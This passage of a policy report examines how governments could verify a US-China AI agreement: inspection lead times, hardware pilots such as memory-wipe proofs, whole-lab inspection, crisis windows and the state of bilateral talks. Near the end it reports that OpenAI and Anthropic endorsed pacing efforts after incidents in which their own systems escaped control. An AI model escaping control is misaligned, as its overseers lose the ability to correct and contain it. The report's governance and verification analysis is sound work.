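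The table adds physical inspection to the six layers. The lead times for inspection and hardware come from Scher and Thiergart, and the assessments of the personnel-based layers come from Baker and colleagues.

| Tool | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | At once, if governments grant access | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| National intelligence | Already in use for other purposes | Hard for third parties to check |
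| Whistleblower programmes | After little preparation | Depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | After little preparation | Some people lie well |
| Sensors and other monitoring equipment | Months to years for mass production | Unfinished methods for analysing the data |
| Secure processors added to existing hardware | 1–3 years | Both sides must trust the processor |
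| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | Neither side can fully check a finished chip |

The estimate for new chips includes the time they need to replace much of the existing stock. Some of the methods also need a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors can repeat jobs or test models without leaking them. Scher and Thiergart say that building one might require years of collaboration, because each government would worry that the other had tampered with the chips.

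Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, are more optimistic about equipment outside the chips. They think focused work might produce it in as little as several months, though they acknowledge many unanswered questions about installing it on a large scale. They believe governments cannot yet verify rules about data centre computation but could after five years of serious effort, and possibly "within a few years".

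These figures are expert judgements from 2024 and 2025. They are based on published research and, for the RAND paper, 18 interviews, but nobody had built a complete system whose lead time could be measured. The lead times also start only when serious work begins. If a well-funded programme had begun when Scher and Thiergart published their report in November 2024, the added processors would have been due between November 2025 and November 2027, and the new chips between November 2026 and November 2029.

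### What engineers have built since

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) found that researchers had proposed few practical mechanisms, and it concentrated on military systems such as drones. Engineers are now testing verification equipment on data centre hardware, but on a very small scale.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with a system that recomputes some of the rack's work and compares the results. Repeating a calculation on AI chips can give slightly different numbers, so the system has to distinguish harmless differences from signs that the operator ran a different model.

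The company has also published results for a component that proves a machine's memory is empty, so that no undeclared program or data can remain there. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how it works. The inspector sends the machine a short starting number, from which the machine calculates enough further numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for an answer. A machine that has stored them can reply at once, while a machine that has kept something else in the same space must recalculate them and will miss the deadline. The test is secure if

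q < γ

where q is the number of calculation steps the machine can complete before the deadline, and γ is the smallest number of steps needed to recreate a missing value. One of Amodo's processors could do 40.9 million steps per second. With a deadline of one millisecond, q was therefore 40,900, and the engineers set γ at 65,536.

Filling about 140 gigabytes in one piece would have taken this processor 61 hours. The engineers reduced the estimated time to 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system by dividing the memory into blocks and using the AI chips as well. Disks are much slower, and wiping the tray's 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours. If inspectors required a weekly wipe, 43 minutes would take up less than half a percent of the operator's computing time, but 24 hours would take up a seventh. The GB200 figures are extrapolated from tests on smaller or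 older equipment, and Amodo has already had to correct its first results, which left out part of the security requirement.

The startup Lucid Computing is working on a larger test inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project using two servers with eight H100 chips each. The equipment must establish where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they have loaded. One target is to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10%.

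The institute's experts will try to defeat the system, and Lucid will not see their test plan in advance. The two organisations have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails, which should make the results more convincing than a company's own demonstration. This appears to be the only pilot so far with government backing. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty. A data centre with 100,000 chips would be more than 6,000 times as large as the pilot, and nobody has worked out how to install and check the equipment on that scale. The system also cannot detect chips that a government has not declared.

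Lucid Computing reports that Amodo's review of the field found good progress on algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. The review graded physical security, the installation of taps and the security of the computers that repeat jobs as "not on track". Experts had not yet started testing the recomputation method by trying to defeat it. Lucid offers free use of a site in Sunnyvale, California, to outside researchers who commit to publishing their findings. The site has one cabinet installed, and Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee AI chips there.

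Other systems have been designed but not built. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres using parts already on the market. It would not need computers that both sides trust. One government, its rival and a third party would each supply a small cluster, all three clusters would check the same sample of jobs, and only matching results would leave the building. Cankaya writes that governments should be able to deploy such a system in weeks or months, but this is a design goal, not a measured result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which covers one component, estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to an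 early prototype.

Governments have done less than the startups, as far as public information shows. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity.

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check, and compare verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. The paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on a description of the problem, but it does not commit either government to anything.

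### Sending inspectors instead of waiting

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments do not need to wait for any of this equipment. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

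Much of the necessary monitoring already exists, according to the article. Most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so they could give inspectors access to these records instead of building a new system. Inspectors could then enforce rules that would be very hard to check from outside, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research by themselves. To look for hidden projects, inspectors would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips in declared projects, and would also check satellite images and electricity data.

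Scher and Thiergart agree that more access can often make up for missing technology. Whole-lab inspection is therefore a serious alternative for a government that wants to begin quickly. It would still need inspectors who understand AI research. The OPCW's first recruits took a 20-week course, and their subject was easier. But hiring and training inspectors should take much less time than designing and replacing chips.

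The main objection to inspecting AI companies is that it would expose their secrets. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how they worked, but anyone who reads an AI company's code and logs learns a great deal about how to build its models. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures this information would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors with access to code might have to live on site, with limits on contact with their home country. They add that if AI were advancing quickly, what the inspectors learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

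AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' secrets already leak. Employees change jobs and publish research, spies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can break into computers. Letting inspectors in would therefore give away little that a rival government could not get anyway.

This reply seems too strong. Stolen information is usually incomplete, and the thief cannot be sure of getting more next month, while an inspector would have permanent access to everything. If leaks revealed almost as much as inspectors would, each government would already know a good deal about the other's training runs and would have less need for inspectors. The country with the better models would have more to lose from mutual access. The proposal also focuses on companies, but Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI too. A government might admit inspectors to a commercial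 laboratory but keep them away from a military project that used the same kind of chips.

Better technology could reduce the number of secrets inspectors see, but Daley argues that it could also make an agreement harder to reach. Records that seem harmless may reveal how often a company runs experiments or how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, especially when analysts combine them with satellite images, hiring data and published research. Better AI would help inspectors find violations in these records and help spies find secrets in them. A government would also have to worry about what future AI systems could learn from records its rival had stored.

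A government that fears spying might restrict the data it provides, which would leave its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's politicians might then demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying. Daley therefore wants engineers to measure what each monitoring system reveals beyond what it is meant to, and wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept.

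The designs that give inspectors only fingerprints of the data are meant to meet this demand. As Daley points out, it is not yet known whether they would work against a hostile government. Lucid's test should provide some evidence, because it will measure unintended leaks as well as attempts to cheat. Daley's argument rests mainly on the history of nuclear and biological weapons, and there is no AI agreement to test it on. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that better sensors alone would bring two suspicious governments to an agreement.

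The choice between inspectors and equipment therefore depends mostly on how much access governments would allow. If a crisis frightened them enough to open their laboratories, inspectors could start work while engineers finished the equipment, which is how a slowdown would develop according to AI Frontiers. If governments refused to let inspectors read code, inspectors could still count chips and check cables, but they couldn't confirm what the chips were computing until the equipment was ready.

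### Whether AI could shorten the wait

AI could do some of the inspectors' work. AI Frontiers suggests that agents could search a company's records and pass possible violations to human inspectors. In the MIRI draft, Cankaya describes an early version by Hausenloy and Li. They used Anthropic's Claude to judge whether chips were training a model or running one, based on data such as power and memory use. An AI inspector that reported only its verdict might also protect secrets better than a person could. But both governments would have to trust it, and it would have to be hard to mislead.

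AI could also help engineers develop the equipment, for example by writing software and finding flaws in designs, but it would do less to speed up manufacturing and installation. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor for reporting a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. If AI halved the development time, the total would fall from 24–36 months to 18–24. Even if development took no time, production and fitting would take a year. Each government would want to examine any design that came from the other side's AI, although its own AI could help with that.

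The same AI labour would speed up the research that the agreement was meant to control. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would become 27 times as efficient during a 36-month wait. If AI cut the wait to 24 months but also doubled the pace of algorithmic research, so that each year brought two years' worth of progress, they would become 81 times as efficient. The equipment would arrive a year sooner, but the original threshold would be further out of date by then.

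## Reaching an AI deal in a short crisis

Governments might be willing to limit AI for only a short time after a serious accident or attack, when leaders accept restraints that they would refuse in calmer times. Engineers would need months or years to finish much of the equipment for verifying an AI agreement. If governments stay willing for a year, officials can do a good deal of the work after the shock, but if they have only two months, they will have to use whatever already exists.

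### How long crisis windows last

Two Cold War cases give a rough idea of how quickly states can reach an agreement after a crisis. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended on 28 October 1962, when the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty 281 days later, on 5 August 1963. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. A convention on early notification of nuclear accidents opened for signature 153 days later, on 26 September.

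These cases suggest that a window can last at least five to nine months. They don't show when either window closed, because a signature shows only that leaders were still willing to make a deal that day.

The missile crisis was also a less direct cause of the test ban treaty than it appears from the dates. Governments had been negotiating a ban since 1958, and the crisis revived those talks. Baker quotes a retired diplomat who worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called the 1962 crisis the trigger for serious negotiations on nuclear weapons. That treaty opened for signature in 1968, so counting it as a result of the crisis would extend the window for reaching a deal to more than five years.

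Neither the test ban nor the notification convention included on-site inspections, which made both easier to agree on quickly. An AI agreement with inspections would probably take longer. Even if governments signed one 153 days after a shock and then matched the INF Treaty's 206 days from signing to first inspections, the first inspectors would set out almost a year after the shock. Leaders might have lost interest by then, and if the legislatures had not yet voted, the agreement could fail.

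Two successes also cannot show how often such crises pass without an agreement. People remember these two as opportunities because treaties followed. They could be two of four comparable crises, in which case half produced nothing, or two of forty, in which case 95% produced nothing. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would have to list the crises first, before looking at what followed, and then count the agreements. The list would include cases such as the US-Iran memorandum of June 2026, which expired without a deal.

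### How much could change during the delay

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. If capacity kept growing at that rate, it would multiply over a lag of L days by

4.6^(L/365)

The table applies this formula to four delays. The last column uses an invented slower rate for comparison.

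| Delay | Days | Growth at 4.6-fold a year | Growth at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, entry into force to first inspection | 67 | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| INF Treaty, signature to first inspection | 206 | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| New START, signature to first inspection | 370 | 4.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Two years | 730 | 21-fold | 6.3-fold |

Epoch expects the pace to slow, so the 21-fold figure in particular is more of an upper bound than a forecast. Growth in the world's capacity also doesn't measure how much a cheater would gain. If two countries both keep building, neither pulls ahead just because verification is late. Under a freeze, the growth should stop, and a cheater would gain only what it could build or buy in secret.

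The test for a tolerable gap, g × L < A, needs a change here because g, the cheater's monthly gain, would not stay constant. Suppose two countries have 100 units of capacity each when they sign a freeze, and each would otherwise have grown 4.6-fold a year. One of them secretly keeps adding a tenth of what it would have added without the deal. After t years its hidden capacity is

10 × (4.6^t − 1)

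The hidden lead grows by about 1.4 units in the first month and faster each month after that. It reaches 3 units after 67 days, 37 after 370 days and 202 after two years. If a hidden lead starts to matter at 50 units, the other country could wait about 14 months for adequate monitoring. It could wait about three years if the lead kept growing by only 1.4 units a month. A delay as long as New START's would therefore be just about tolerable, but a two-year delay would not.

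Most of these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much a country can hide. A cheater that hid a fifth of its growth would pass 50 units in about 10 months, so a delay as long as New START's would be too long. If it hid a tenth and growth was 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 23 months. A freeze on chip production would probably slow the cheater further, since a secret programme could not sustain the industry's earlier growth once chip sales had stopped.

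### Ways to start sooner

The most direct way to shorten the lag is to build the verification system before the crisis. Chips with stronger security could take two to five years, so they would help in a short crisis only if work on them had started long before. But governments and companies would have to pay for tools that no agreement yet requires.

A deal could also begin with the activities that are easiest to observe, as the 1963 test ban did when it left out underground tests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) discuss how this might work for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that a data centre with the equivalent of more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find centres with around 10,000. They are unsure about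 centres with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

One version they consider would therefore cover the largest data centres within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 chips in the next 30. At Epoch's rate, the world's capacity would grow by only about 18% in those 40 days. However, owners of smaller centres would have more time to hide chips. The test ban moved nuclear testing underground, and a freeze on large data centres could similarly move training to many small ones if engineers learned to connect them well enough.

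Scher and colleagues chose a stricter rule for their main draft. It would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. They picked 16 because a group of that size would need about two years to complete a training run of the size that the draft bans. The draft sets these time limits:

| Task | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Find all clusters above the limit, move them to declared facilities and submit a register | 120 days after entry into force |
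| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Announce a planned transfer of chips | 14 days beforehand |
| Admit a challenge inspection | 24 hours after the governing council calls for it |
| Withdraw from the agreement | 12 months' notice |

The 120-day deadline seems realistic for large data centres, which Scher and colleagues think governments could locate in days or weeks, but optimistic for a cluster of 20 chips in a university basement. They acknowledge that moving chips could take longer than finding them, because some monitored facilities might need more space. When the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, fewer than half of the states that owed a declaration submitted it on time.

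Challenge inspections may also be slower than the 24-hour limit suggests. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China and would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block a search of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both governments run their own verification efforts, with access to everything the agreement's technical body collects.

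Under the draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while the technical body developed tools that could eventually allow fewer visits. AI Frontiers proposes a similar order for whole-lab inspection and suggests that human inspectors alone might sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers worked on better equipment. This is probably the fastest way to start a broad agreement, if governments are frightened enough to let foreign inspectors in.

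Scher and colleagues also say that if the technical body cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. American monitors at Votkinsk were in a much weaker position, because missiles kept leaving the plant while they waited for their X-ray machine. Confirming that a machine is off is far easier than finding out what it is computing, so the rule could protect an agreement when verification equipment arrives late. It would be expensive, though, and the country with more chips in use would lose more, so its government might prefer weaker checks to shutting down data centres.

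Waiting for ratification would slow all these plans. If the draft took 303 days to enter into force, as New START did, the first register would be due on day 423, by which time capacity could have grown 5.9-fold at Epoch's rate. If the governments applied it provisionally from signature, the register would be due on day 120, after 1.7-fold growth.

Provisional application would be easiest for declarations and for promises not to interfere with satellites. It would be harder for foreign inspections, which New START's provisional terms left out. The United States might also need a new law to make AI companies admit inspectors, as it did for chemical companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could move privately owned chips by using its constitutional power to take property for public purposes in return for compensation. Owners would probably challenge that in court.

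In a short crisis, the quickest combination of these options would probably be to freeze the largest data centres at once, apply the declarations provisionally, and send inspectors as soon as each country's law allowed. These steps would not establish what smaller clusters were doing, so the two governments would still have to use the slower tools or accept that gap.

### A deal in stages

Scher and colleagues also describe a slower route that starts before any crisis. They call it a hypothetical scenario, and its six stages have no dates:

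1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a declaration on responsible AI, and both countries begin research on verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, tell each other each year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test methods for checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with the deadlines above.
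5. Researchers use the time to work on making more advanced AI safe.
6. Governments put the solutions into practice.

The main advantage is that the third-stage tests would come before the agreement, so they would count as preparation rather than add to the lag. Engineers could discover sensor failures or leaks of company secrets while little depended on the results. But if a shock came during the first or second stage, leaders might want to skip to the fourth. Inspectors would then be testing their methods under a treaty already in force, as the OPCW's first inspectors did when they arrived at chemical sites without analytical equipment.

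Early stages could also reduce the pressure to go further. A government that has made a declaration and opened a hotline can tell its voters that it has acted. Scher and colleagues expect each stage to reinforce the next, but treaties have not always developed that way. The biological weapons ban, for example, still has no verification system after more than half a century.

### The dispute over preparing early

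Baker argues for building a limited verification system early and expanding it later, as happened with nuclear inspections. International inspectors first visited research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Officials could learn from a small system that inspections did not expose their secrets, and legislators would have a precedent for the next law. Baker adds that research on secure and affordable ways to check chips is also needed, because a small system could not expand without them.

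Many people in the industry now support such work. On 28 July 2026, according to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message after a series of security scares and incidents in which their own systems escaped control.

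The endorsements show that two leading developers accept the goal, at least in public. They are weaker evidence that the companies would accept Chinese inspectors in their offices, since opening their records is a much bigger concession than supporting research on tools.

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that institutions designed before governments' incentives shift tend to fail. The naval arms race after the First World War went on for years despite its cost. Leicht writes that it stopped with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 only once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. The United States does not yet have a similar reason to want an AI treaty. It has most of the leading developers and can regulate them under its own laws, and a treaty would require it to expose some of their secrets to inspectors.

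Leicht also objects that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is and why it matters, so a compromise that suits them at the start of a negotiation may not suit them at the end. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. When AI became a prominent political issue, ministers and heads of government took over, reopened earlier compromises and almost let the law fail. An international agreement negotiated by technology officials could be reopened and put at risk in the same way once defence ministries took an interest.

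Leicht still favours preparing for a crisis. He expects leaders to make AI deals at hastily arranged summits and wants advisers to have short, simple proposals "in the drawer" that leaders can adopt separately. The Iran nuclear deal is his model, because it dealt with one risk from one country and won support from rival powers, although he notes that it did not last.

Leicht and Baker therefore disagree mostly about what to prepare. Baker wants a working system with legal powers, which governments would have to agree to before the crisis. Leicht doubts that they will, and a ministry could keep his proposals until they were needed. But keeping proposals ready doesn't train inspectors or reveal faulty sensors.

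The history of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests that technical work can survive a long period without political agreement, though a treaty may not take effect until the politics improve. Seismologists began planning the treaty's monitoring network 20 years before it was signed, and the planning needed only a modest mandate and no binding limits on any country. The network is in use even though the treaty has never entered into force.

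A government could do much of the useful preparation without a treaty partner. It could keep a register of its own chips, pay for pilots like those at Amodo Design and Lucid Computing, and train people who understand both AI research and inspection. If no deal came, the register would still help it enforce export controls. This preparation mostly avoids Leicht's objection, because it doesn't depend on two rival governments wanting the same thing at the same time. But it can't settle how far each government would trust the other's equipment. Leicht says research so far has made verification more feasible, but not trustworthy enough for highly suspicious governments.

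### Building for the wrong rule

Early preparation could also produce tools for a rule that nobody adopts. Many verification proposals focus on large training runs, but a crisis might begin with existing models, for example if agents carried out a destructive cyberattack. Governments would then want to limit what models do after training. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work.

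Some equipment could still allow the activity an agreement is meant to stop. Slow connections between chips, for example, would prevent large training runs, but many AI agents could continue doing AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. By July 2026, the AI companies' employees were asking for ways to pace automated AI development.

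The CORRTEX cable was a similar case, because it would have been of little use under a complete test ban.

Preparing for several possible rules is safer. A register of chips, trained inspectors and agreed procedures for entering a data centre would help verify limits on training models, running them or building new data centres. A device that recognises only one kind of computation is a riskier investment, though it may be the only way to verify some rules. Leicht's advice to make proposals modular could apply to equipment too.

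### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but public accounts of the talks do not mention verification. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

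The White House said the US-China dialogue, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list that topic. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

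Like the convention that followed Chernobyl, the incident channel asks governments to warn each other but allows no inspections. It is less developed than the convention. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

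It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention a separate session or verification. Trump opposed global AI rules the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This fits Leicht's view that the United States will consider only narrow deals with one country at a time.

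The clearest result concerned military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not explain how either country would check this. Counting chips would not help, because the same chips can run a system whether or not an officer approves its decisions. An inspector would need access to military command systems, which both governments guard closely. Most of the verification tools now in development therefore could not check the first limit on AI use that the two presidents have endorsed.

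The two countries have a statement by their leaders and plans for a communication channel, which are parts of the first and second stages that Scher and colleagues describe. They have not announced joint research on verification, declarations of data centres or advance notice of training runs. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own. If it succeeds, inspectors will learn less from Nvidia's sales records about how many AI chips China has, and will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

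Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss unresolved tariff issues.
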